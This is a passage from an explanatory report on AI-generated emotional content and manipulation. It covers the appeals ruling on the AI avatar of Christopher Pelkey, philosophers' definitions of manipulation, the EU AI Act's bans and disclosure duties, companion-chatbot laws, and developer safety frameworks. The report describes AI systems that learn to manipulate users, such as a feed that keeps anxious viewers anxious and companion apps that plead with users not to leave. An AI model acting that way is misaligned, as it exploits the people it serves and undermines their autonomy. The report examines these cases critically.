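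The central idea in the opinion, which Bot Mutiny quotes at length, is that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. If Wales tells a judge that her brother would have forgiven his killer, the judge hears a sister's opinion and can consider how well she knew Pelkey and what she hopes to achieve. It is harder to recognize the statement as hers if a figure with Pelkey's face says that he believes in forgiveness.

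The court didn't think the opening announcement solved this. The figure had said it was an AI recreation but also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. They did not object to the real footage in the video. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), the court faulted the video for presenting Wales's imagined statements as though they came directly from Pelkey.

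Kristen Reller, who represented Horcasitas on appeal, argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and gave the words an authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud. Gault's headline attributes the phrase to the court, but the article attributes it to Horcasitas, as do Brown and the Associated Press.

The two objections would rule out different things. Victim impact statements are often extremely emotional. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Martinson that he had seen people cry and rage at sentencings and had once broken up a fight. A rule against too much emotion could exclude many ordinary statements, whereas a rule against attributing invented words to a dead man would still let his sister say what she likes in her own name. Emotion did count in the ruling, since the judges cited Lang's enthusiasm as evidence that the video had affected him,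 but they objected to the video itself as unreliable.

### The case for allowing the video

Prosecutors and the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, defended the video as an accurate portrayal of Pelkey's character. The state argued that the video reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, that the two had been close, and that the video was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written and his brother had read in court. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they also argued the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos that families show at sentencings. Prosecutors also denied that Lang had considered the video when choosing the sentence.

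Reller disagreed about the credit for the script, arguing that the video never disclosed who wrote it. Both sides have a point. When Wales introduced the video, she told the court that she had kept thinking about what her brother would have said. The figure in the video mentioned his picture and voice in its announcement, but the defence found nothing there about the script.

Lang's remarks also support both sides. Kim quotes him telling the family that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it." The phrase "as you saw it" suggests he remembered that he was hearing Wales's interpretation and not Chris's own words, a distinction the appeals court thought the video had erased. But his comments about "obvious forgiveness" suggest that he forgot it. The appeals judges decided that there was "no question" the video had played a role, though they conceded that the record didn't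 show precisely how.

Several experts had not been very worried about the video in 2025. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in legal cases, told Kim that she saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because a judge, not a jury, was watching. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought the video's value outweighed the risk of prejudice.

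Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, made the objection that came closest to the ruling. She told Martinson that nobody could know what Pelkey thought of the man who shot him, because a traumatic event can change even lifelong beliefs. She would have accepted an avatar reading something he had written about forgiveness. The words would then be reliable, but the avatar's delivery might still not be. Melanie Foote of Kentucky's public defender agency pointed out that AI can give a dead person a tone of voice or a facial expression that was never theirs.

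### How the two cases compare

| | Explosive Media's videos | The video of Christopher Pelkey |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Social media users around the world | One judge, with more than 20 people in court |
| Purpose | To mock Trump and weaken American support for the war | To humanise Pelkey and move the judge |
| Disclosure | Visibly animated, but with a disputed link to the Iranian state | Announced as AI, with a dispute over whether it credited the script |
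| Evidence of effect | Views and news coverage | The judge's praise and the sentence |

Whether disclosure can work as a remedy depends on what is disclosed. A label saying that AI had made the cartoon would tell viewers little, because nobody could mistake a toy Trump for the real one. Knowing who was behind it would tell them more. In the courtroom, everyone knew that Wales had brought the video and that AI had made it, but its form still encouraged the judge to treat her thoughts as her brother's.

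A gentle message can also do harm. Explosive Media's videos are hostile, but viewers who dislike them can scroll past, and no single viewer decides the course of the war. The video of Pelkey expressed forgiveness, but it was shown to the judge, who alone could decide how long Horcasitas would spend in prison. According to Lamm, in WOKV, the defence had no advance notice of the video.

The evidence of an effect is stronger for the courtroom video, because Lang explained his reaction aloud and then made a decision, while a count of 83 million views doesn't record how anyone reacted or what they did next. But no one knows what sentence Lang would have given without the video. The appeals court was deciding whether the sentencing had been fair, so it didn't need to estimate how many months the video had added.

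The new hearing may offer a hint. It had no date as of early October 2026, but Gault reports that Lang will preside again and that Wales is prepared to read her brother's script herself. A lawyer has warned the family that using AI again could lead to another appeal. Lang may therefore hear the same words without the AI-generated face and voice. This will be a poor test of the video's effect, because he has already seen it and knows that a higher court objected to it. And since 10.5 years was the most he could impose the first time, the sentence can hardly be longer without the video.

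## When does moving people become manipulating them?

A film can make strangers weep, a sermon can make a congregation feel guilty, and a lullaby can soothe a baby to sleep. All of these steer feelings on purpose, and few people object. So a video isn't manipulative just because it was generated to produce a chosen emotion. Whether it is manipulative must depend on something else, such as what the sender hides, whether the emotion suits the facts, or what the sender cares about.

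Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about what manipulation is. According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. Gorin questions this view. One difficulty with it is that a lot of innocent influence doesn't work through reasoning either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview, which reveals little about what someone is like day to day.

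### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The influence may work through emotions, and the manipulator must intend it to be hidden. Only hiddenness is strictly necessary, but exploiting people's weaknesses in making decisions is a way to make hidden influence work, and targeting the influence at particular people makes it more worrying. Their shorter companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes online manipulators as targeting and exploiting those weaknesses.

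An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials put it there to make them quit. Viewers of the charity's flood film may not know how a minor key affects them, but they know that the charity wants money and chose sad music to help raise it. Susser and colleagues would call the cigarette picture manipulative, however, if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to use it, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers.

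A guilt trip can be just as open and still seem manipulative. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

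Susser and colleagues reply that people who recognise a guilt trip still make their own decision. In their view, people who can't resist it have been coerced, and those who can but give in anyway have acted for bad reasons. This is plausible for Janice, who could still have gone to New York. But it would also mean that a charity wasn't manipulating viewers if it first announced that it was about to make them feel guilty, however unfair the guilt.

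Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation whenever the victim notices it, which makes victims partly responsible for preventing it. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An advertiser can be guilty of such a practice even if one alert viewer notices it.

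### Emotions that fit

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true and relevant, and desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs and draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

In one of his examples, Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Her fear is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to which family they visit.

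Emotions can also help people see what matters. Someone may read that a flood has displaced thousands of families and give it no further thought, and pity can correct that. Noggle imagines a speaker who describes starving children in Rwanda vividly enough to make him give their suffering its proper weight. He concludes that this isn't manipulation, but he does count it as manipulation when a charity fails to mention that a very high share of donations goes on overheads, including large salaries. Footage of a crying child therefore doesn't by itself make a film honest or manipulative.

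The hardest question for this account is who decides which emotions are appropriate. Noggle says the person doing the influencing does. He compares this to lying, since people who say something false but believe it aren't lying. It follows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, although Noggle thinks he may be doing something worse. Gillian Brock suggested a counterexample to Noggle, an advertiser who believes his own exaggerations. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone either, but doubts that many like him exist. Janice's father wouldn't be manipulating her either, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty.

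An objective standard would avoid these results, but it would require someone to determine how much pity a flood warrants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed a broader account in 2025. On this account, manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which include giving in to pressure against one's better judgment. That could cover Janice's case if she still believed she should go.

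### Reflection and reasons

The legal scholar Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that manipulation is a matter of degree. An attempt to influence a choice is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Without "sufficiently", the definition might cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. One of Sunstein's examples is a campaign advertisement that shows unflattering photographs of an opponent, plays frightening music and quotes the opponent accurately but out of context. Voters can still think about the advertisement, but it does little to help them do so.

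It is hard to say how much reflection is enough for a one-minute film. Some reactions, such as being attracted to a food, don't normally involve reflection. Sunstein acknowledges that changing such a reaction with vivid pictures might be manipulative even though there was no deliberation to bypass, but he leaves the question open. This gap is important because a soundtrack works largely on such reactions. He is clearer about moods, and says that taking a friend to lunch to cheer her up isn't manipulation unless you are also trying to influence a choice.

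Klenk instead argues that people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for it. One test is whether they would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. For example, the designers of a meditation app might send reminders because these show users why a break is worthwhile, or only because they increase use of the app. The reminders are manipulative in the second case. The charity's producer could likewise ask whether they chose a close-up of the child because it shows what the flood did to families or only because it raised more money in testing.

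This definition is very broad. A father singing a lullaby doesn't care whether the tune gives his baby a reason to sleep, so by this definition he is manipulating the baby. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and that sellers often manipulate buyers, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. But then we need a separate theory to explain why a scam is wrong and a lullaby isn't. The definition also covers Janice's father less clearly than Klenk suggests, because he seems to think his fear is a reason for her to stay at home and makes sure she knows about it.

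### Four cases

The following invented cases show where the definitions disagree:

1. A tense woman asks an app for something calming, and it generates a video of a quiet river with slow piano music.
2. The charity's film gives true facts about the flood and what donations buy, and says on screen that the child is AI-generated. The producer believes that people should care more about the victims.
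3. A clothes shop's system infers from a man's late-night posts that he is lonely. It immediately sends him a generated advertisement in which a group of friends welcomes someone wearing the shop's jacket.
4. A video feed learns that anxious people watch for longer and serves content that keeps them anxious. Nobody at the company asked for this.

| Case | Hidden influence | Away from ideals | Too little reflection | Careless about reasons |
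|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calming video | No | No | No, because it steers no choice | Yes, but harmlessly |
| Charity film | No | No | Borderline | Depends why the producer chose each shot |
| Jacket advertisement | Yes | Yes, unless the shop believes its own message | Yes | Yes |
| Anxious feed | Only if someone intends it | Only if someone intends it | Probably | Yes |

The philosophers didn't write about these cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

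The definitions largely agree about the jacket advertisement but suggest different remedies. If the advertisement began with "You are seeing this because you seem lonely", its influence would no longer be hidden. Noggle could still object that it makes loneliness seem relevant to buying a jacket, and Klenk could still object that the shop chose this method because the method sells jackets. Zaire's knowledge of marketing didn't protect her from the advertisement either.

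Whether the charity is manipulating its viewers depends a lot on the notice about the child. Without it, many viewers would believe that she exists, and most of these philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation. The producer could reply that the pity is appropriate anyway, because real children suffered in the same way. That reasonably defends viewers' pity for the flood's victims, but it doesn't justify taking money from someone who thinks he is helping this particular girl.

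The anxious feed is a hard case because nobody chose the emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, that an algorithm without intent doesn't manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also blame the designers for not taking enough care to avoid manipulative effects. The last response seems the most useful because it focuses on what the company could have checked. Once the company has evidence that anxiety keeps people watching, it is making a choice if it leaves the system unchanged.

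### What AI generation might add

People complained about emotional advertising long before generative AI. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its targets to people attacked by demons that instil a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 to argue that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. Anyone who thinks AI-generated content is worse needs to explain what it does that earlier advertising didn't.

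One answer is that each extra version of a message now costs only a few dollars. This is the important change, because television already reaches millions of people cheaply. A sender can make thousands of versions and keep whichever works best without knowing why it works. On Klenk's account, this makes carelessness likely, because nobody picked the winning version for the reasons it gives viewers. Advertisers and film studios also test different versions, but they can afford fewer.

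Another is individual tailoring. Good salespeople have always adapted to each customer, but they can deal with only a few at a time. Susser and colleagues argue that online manipulation has practically no such limit. The WhatsApp experiment in India tested only videos tailored to past purchases, so it is less clear how much tailoring to people's feelings adds.

Private delivery may be the most serious addition. Letters and phone calls are private too, but campaigns that wanted a large audience usually had to show many people the same thing. Journalists and government analysts could examine the Lego-style war videos because the videos were public. If a system makes a different film for each viewer and keeps no copies, critics have nothing to examine. A viewer may also assume that everybody saw the same film, when the system chose the frightening scene for her. Susser and colleagues regard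 undermining such normally reliable assumptions as a way of hiding influence. But this problem comes from how companies deliver and store content, and a company could publish every version it generates.

Finally, a generated work may have no author who feels anything. The political theorist Keith Dowding, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks people trying to persuade others in a democracy shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share. A music model can write a lament whether or not it feels grief. But actors cry on cue, and a hired composer may feel nothing about the flood. Whether the charity's staff care about the victims seems more important, since they are making the appeal. This reply is weaker when no person has chosen or even seen the film. A human writer might have refused to exploit a lonely man, but an automated system will do it unless its designers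 prevent it.

Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems couldn't understand causality, let alone reasons. This argument is weaker now that models can explain causes and compare arguments. A designer can therefore tell a model to choose scenes that help viewers understand the flood, but can also tell it to maximise donations.

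Every film has some emotional tone, but that doesn't by itself justify choosing whichever tone is most effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

### Agreeing to the goal but not the means

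People sometimes want others to influence their emotions. Audiences expect a drama to play on their feelings, and a smoker desperate to quit may welcome pictures that frighten her. Sunstein concludes that a person's consent can justify manipulating them, but that transparency and democratic approval can't.

The woman who asked for a calming video consented to feeling calmer, but not to everything that might calm her. The app might calm her by imitating her late mother's voice, or by telling her falsely that her medical tests were clear. The false news might calm her most, but her relief would rest on a false belief. A more reasonable reading is that her request covers methods she would expect, such as slow music, and any others she would accept if someone explained them first.

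Sunstein suggests that another sign of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they learn what happened. The woman would hardly feel betrayed to learn that the app had chosen slow piano music to relax her, but she might if she learned that it had waited until she was relaxed to offer her an expensive subscription. By timing the offer this way, the app would also be steering her choice, so Sunstein's exception for lifting someone's mood would no longer apply.

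Consent is weaker still when people have only accepted a company's standard terms, as in the Facebook experiment, because they may not know the goal or the means. Medical ethicists widely believe that a patient's consent isn't valid if someone manipulated the patient into giving it. By the same reasoning, a user's permission wouldn't justify an app tracking her emotions if the app got that permission by showing her a video designed to make her feel guilty for refusing.

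### Children and people in distress

Susser and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that all humans share from those that depend on circumstances, such as poverty, discrimination or a person's own history. The two kinds can reinforce each other. For example, companies and governments may hold more data about heavily monitored communities, which makes the individual weaknesses of people in them easier to find.

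In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could target teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook said the tools described in the document weren't for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues conclude that targeting teenagers this way would clearly be manipulative, but that it is uncertain whether Facebook did it.

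Children and people in distress can need protection for different reasons. A six-year-old may not realise that a cartoon is trying to sell her something, even when her parents can see it. A grieving adult may fully understand the sales pitch but find it harder to resist. A warning label might therefore help the adult a little but would hardly help the child.

But responding to someone's distress isn't always wrong. The lonely man might be glad to hear about a local walking group at the same moment that the jacket advertisement would exploit him. His loneliness is relevant to whether he should join the group, and joining might relieve it.

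Calling an appeal manipulative also risks treating adults as if they couldn't decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire's criticism that two economists had called sales practices manipulative because they themselves thought the resulting purchases were irrational. Someone who gives more to the flood appeal than an expert thinks wise may care more about floods than the expert does.

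### Are feelings that someone else induces inauthentic?

A feeling that someone else has engineered can still be your own, though some people disagree. Pity caused by a film is still pity, and people cry at novels while knowing that the characters don't exist. If outside influence made a feeling inauthentic, hardly any feelings would be authentic.

Susser and colleagues offer a more useful standard. They describe autonomous people as able to reflect critically on their values, desires and goals, and to endorse them as their own. By this standard, a donor's pity is authentic if she could learn how a charity's film produced it and still stand by it. She could probably do so after learning that AI had composed its piano music, but she might not if she learned that the charity had discovered her guilt about her father's death and written the narration to remind her of him.

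The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation. Her main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is romantic love, which people often cultivate with behaviour we could call manipulative. Someone who dims the lights and puts on a favourite song before a date is trying to produce a feeling, and the other person may be delighted to find out.

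An authentic feeling can still be a mistake. A viewer might fully endorse his anger at a politician after watching a generated video of something that never happened. Knowing how the music and editing had affected him wouldn't correct the mistake if he still believed the event was real.

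## What do laws and company rules forbid?

By most of the philosophers' definitions, a clothes shop that targets a lonely man is manipulating him even if he loses only the price of a jacket. The European Union's AI Act forbids manipulation only when it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Consumer law, disclosure duties, chatbot laws and developers' own policies cover some of what the Act leaves out. None of these rules forbids content merely because it is designed to produce a chosen emotion.

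### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans manipulation when four conditions hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set them out:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
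3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding, but they are the most detailed indication of how the authorities may interpret the Act.

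The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice or words masked by other sounds. The Commission also describes them as influencing people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions. Although that description, read literally, could cover most film scores, since few viewers know how a minor key affects them, most of the examples involve something people can't consciously perceive, unlike the charity's piano.

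Manipulative techniques are more relevant to music and video. The Commission gives the example of background audio or images that alter people's moods, perhaps by making them more anxious, and influence their behaviour to the point of significant harm. Another example is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them.

Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative answers earn better ratings during training. So a company can't defend a feed that keeps people anxious just by showing that nobody asked for that effect. The company has a stronger defence if the manipulation was incidental and it took appropriate precautions against likely harm.

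Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. That makes the ban broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which covers only hidden influence.

Authorities normally judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by considering its effect on an average member of the group it targets. When a system tailors content to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead. They don't have to wait for the effect to occur, but they need evidence that the system can produce it or is likely to.

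The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the person influenced. For example, a video could sway a judge against a defendant, which was the issue in *State v. Horcasitas*. Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are.

### People the Act specially protects

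Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it can apply even if the system doesn't use a manipulative technique or appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that these vulnerabilities already limit that ability.

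Extreme poverty counts as a specific situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness doesn't, because anybody can be lonely. The man in the jacket advertisement would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which requires significant harm, and the price of a jacket is unlikely to amount to that.

The Commission's examples for children include a toy that rewards them for increasingly risky challenges, and a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. It also warns about systems that simulate human emotions in ways that foster unhealthy attachment. It distinguishes these from ordinary toys, games and learning apps, and from ways of engaging users that respect their autonomy and don't seriously harm them.

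### Testing the ban on two examples

Suppose a video feed shows users more gloomy clips because those clips keep them watching. The users feel slightly worse, but none of them can point to a decision, illness or financial loss that the feed caused.

Second, suppose a man has lost his job and fallen behind on his rent. A lender's system identifies him from his postcode and missed payments, then generates a video for him. In the video, a father can't afford his daughter's birthday party, and slow piano music plays. Then the father takes out a loan, the music moves to a major key and the guests arrive. The unemployed man borrows €3,000 on terms he can't meet.

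| Element | Gloomy feed | Loan advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | Holds | Holds |
| Forbidden technique, for 5(1)(a) | Uncertain | Probably holds |
| Exploited vulnerability, for 5(1)(b) | Fails, unless it exploits a group such as children | Holds |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Fails, with no provable decision | Holds if the video plausibly led him to borrow |
| Significant harm | Fails | Probably holds |

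These verdicts apply the guidelines to invented cases, and a real authority would look at the facts more closely.

The feed's operator could argue that people chose to keep watching. Even if an authority decided that the feed had impaired this choice, slightly worse moods would probably not count as significant harm. The Commission treats the scale of harm as relevant, but says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". An effect as small as the one in Facebook's experiment couldn't qualify just because it reached millions of people.

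The Commission's example of a permitted system is a music platform that infers users' emotions and recommends songs to match. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely, but the platform in its example also avoids playing too many depressing songs. A platform without that precaution would have a weaker case for being permitted, especially if its data showed that some listeners were becoming depressed. A feed could fall under Article 5(1)(b) if there were evidence that it was causing anxiety or eating disorders in teenagers.

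The loan advertisement closely resembles another of the Commission's examples, in which an algorithm targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The case is weakest on causation, because the man might have borrowed the money anyway. The authority would need to show only a plausible causal link, which doesn't require a controlled experiment, and the lender's records of whom it targeted and why would help a great deal.

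If the lender had shown the same video to everyone, it would be harder to argue that it exploited this man's situation. If its system had singled out poor people by accident, the Commission wouldn't automatically treat this as exploitation. But it would if the lender knew that the system was unlawfully discriminating against them and was likely to cause serious harm, and didn't correct it.

### Where consumer law goes further

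The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities don't have to prove significant harm, or that anyone's behaviour changed. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it in a distorting way.

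Under the directive, a practice is also more likely to count as aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a consumer's serious misfortune. This could apply to a company that times an advertisement to someone's bereavement. It might also help the man who bought the jacket, but he would have to show that his loneliness was serious enough to impair his judgment and that the shop knew about it.

The directive might cover even the gloomy feed, because the Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to scroll as a consumer decision. But an authority would still have to show that the feed was unfair, and showing that it was depressing wouldn't be enough. The directive covers only traders dealing with consumers, so it doesn't apply to election campaigns and applies to charities only when they act as traders.

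The Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act to address problems such as addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned a proposal for late 2026. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the act, so companies have no duties under it as of December 2026.

Television has a simpler rule. EU audiovisual law bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications outright, without asking whether they harmed anyone.

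### Inferring emotions at work and in school

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the Act's bans on manipulation, it doesn't require proof of harm. The Commission explains that workers and students are in a weak position to object. Recital 44 also cites serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition.

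The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, heartbeats, brain signals and typing rhythms, but not from the content of written text. It probably also doesn't cover a feed that estimates someone's mood from the videos they skip, though skipped videos could reveal as much about mood as a frown.

A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices, subject to other laws, but not in its employees'. A university may not require students to use a language app that reads their emotions, though students may choose to use one themselves. The wristbands that slowed the music for anxious students would raise the same problem if a university made them part of a course. The medical exception would probably not cover them, because the Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress. The Act exempts systems that researchers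 develop and use solely for science.

This article doesn't apply in shops or online advertising. The Commission describes a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, but the ban on manipulation would apply only if the system was likely to cause significant harm.

### What people have a right to know

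Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required four kinds of disclosure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must make them:

| What people encounter | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or other interactive AI system | The system's provider | Make sure people know it is AI, unless this is obvious |
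| Generated text, sound, pictures or video | The generator's provider | Mark it so that software can detect it |
| A system that recognises emotions from biometric data | The organisation using it | Tell the people exposed to it |
| A deepfake, or generated text informing the public about matters of public interest | The organisation using the generator | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated it |

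The charity's flood film would probably need a visible label. The Act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so the invented child counts even if she resembles no real person. If the charity hired an agency and made no decisions about the agency's use of AI, the agency would have to label the film.

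The piano score needs a machine-readable mark because it is synthetic audio. It probably doesn't need a visible label of its own, since it doesn't imitate a person or a real event. The Lego-style war videos probably don't need a deepfake label either, because they don't look authentic.

Using AI to change a video's mood can also require a mark. Minor adjustments to colour and brightness are exempt, but extreme changes that alter the content's meaning or message are not. Making a cheerful street look threatening could therefore require a mark, even if every building in the picture is real.

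The duty to label deepfakes is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Their makers must still disclose the generated content, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. An appeal for money after a flood probably wouldn't qualify, because it is meant to convince viewers that the flood is real.

None of these disclosures has to include which emotion the sender chose. Organisations that use a system to read people's emotions must tell them it is operating, but the AI Act doesn't require them to explain why they use it. Data protection law may. The disclosure duty for interactive AI doesn't cover recommendation systems. Someone could therefore watch properly labelled videos on the gloomy feed all evening without being told that it selects them because sad people keep watching.

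A deepfake can break the ban on manipulation even if it is labelled, and leaving out the label can be part of a deceptive technique.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the wording of the bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion inference. The regulation added bans on nonconsensual sexual or intimate images of identifiable people and on child sexual abuse material.

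| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion inference | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| Disclosure duties in Article 50 | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market by August 2026 | Required since December 2, 2026 |
| Two new bans on sexual content | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| Further duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | Postponed by 16 months, to December 2027 |

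Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the February 2025 guidelines don't cover the new bans. Fines for breaking the marking rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A shop that reads its customers' faces must already tell them so, but it doesn't yet have to meet the Act's wider requirements for high-risk systems because of the postponement described in the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

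The new ban on intimate images instead depends on what the content shows and whether the person consented, so nobody has to prove that it distorted a decision or caused significant harm. Legislators could write the ban this way because they could describe the forbidden pictures, but it would be harder to describe which kinds of sadness to forbid.

### Chinese and American rules on AI companions

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that address emotional manipulation more directly. They cover AI services that simulate human personalities and interact with people emotionally through text, images, audio or video. The rules would forbid these services from using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. Providers would also have to remind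 people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

Another provision would bar emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. This could apply to the companion apps that begged people to stay or described grabbing them by the arm. It is less clear whether hinting that there is one more thing to say would count as obstruction. The draft would not cover a generated film or song that doesn't interact with anyone, however moving it is.

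Two early American state laws focus on disclosure and self-harm. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The chatbots must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in long conversations.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It too requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

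The California law applies to systems with a natural-language interface that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship. A talking video avatar could qualify, but a music generator, film or video feed would not unless it also acted as a companion. Neither state's law has a general ban on making users feel guilty, so an app could plead with users not to leave and still comply with both.

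### What AI developers promise

The EU expects AI providers to prevent manipulation that they can reasonably foresee. The European Commission wants them to build in safeguards, rule out prohibited uses in their terms, and act if they learn that a customer is breaking the rules. In 2025, 12 companies also published or updated their own frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

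Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if it could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably result in harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind tests its own models and decides how to respond to the results.

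This threshold addresses a different problem from the one the loan advertisement poses. A model could help drive hundreds of people into debt without being unusually persuasive if the lender chose its targets well. The threshold also concerns what happens as people interact with a model, so it is hard to apply to a film that somebody generates once and then broadcasts.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through other means, including limits on political campaigning in its usage rules. That October, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests can show whether a chatbot encourages people to depend on it, but not how a customer uses a video after downloading it.

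Outside checks are starting to supplement these promises. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, requires companies that follow it to assess risks including harmful manipulation. But the code, like Google DeepMind's threshold, is aimed at large-scale or high-stakes effects, so a single viewer who feels exploited would do better to complain to a consumer authority.

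### The case against broader bans

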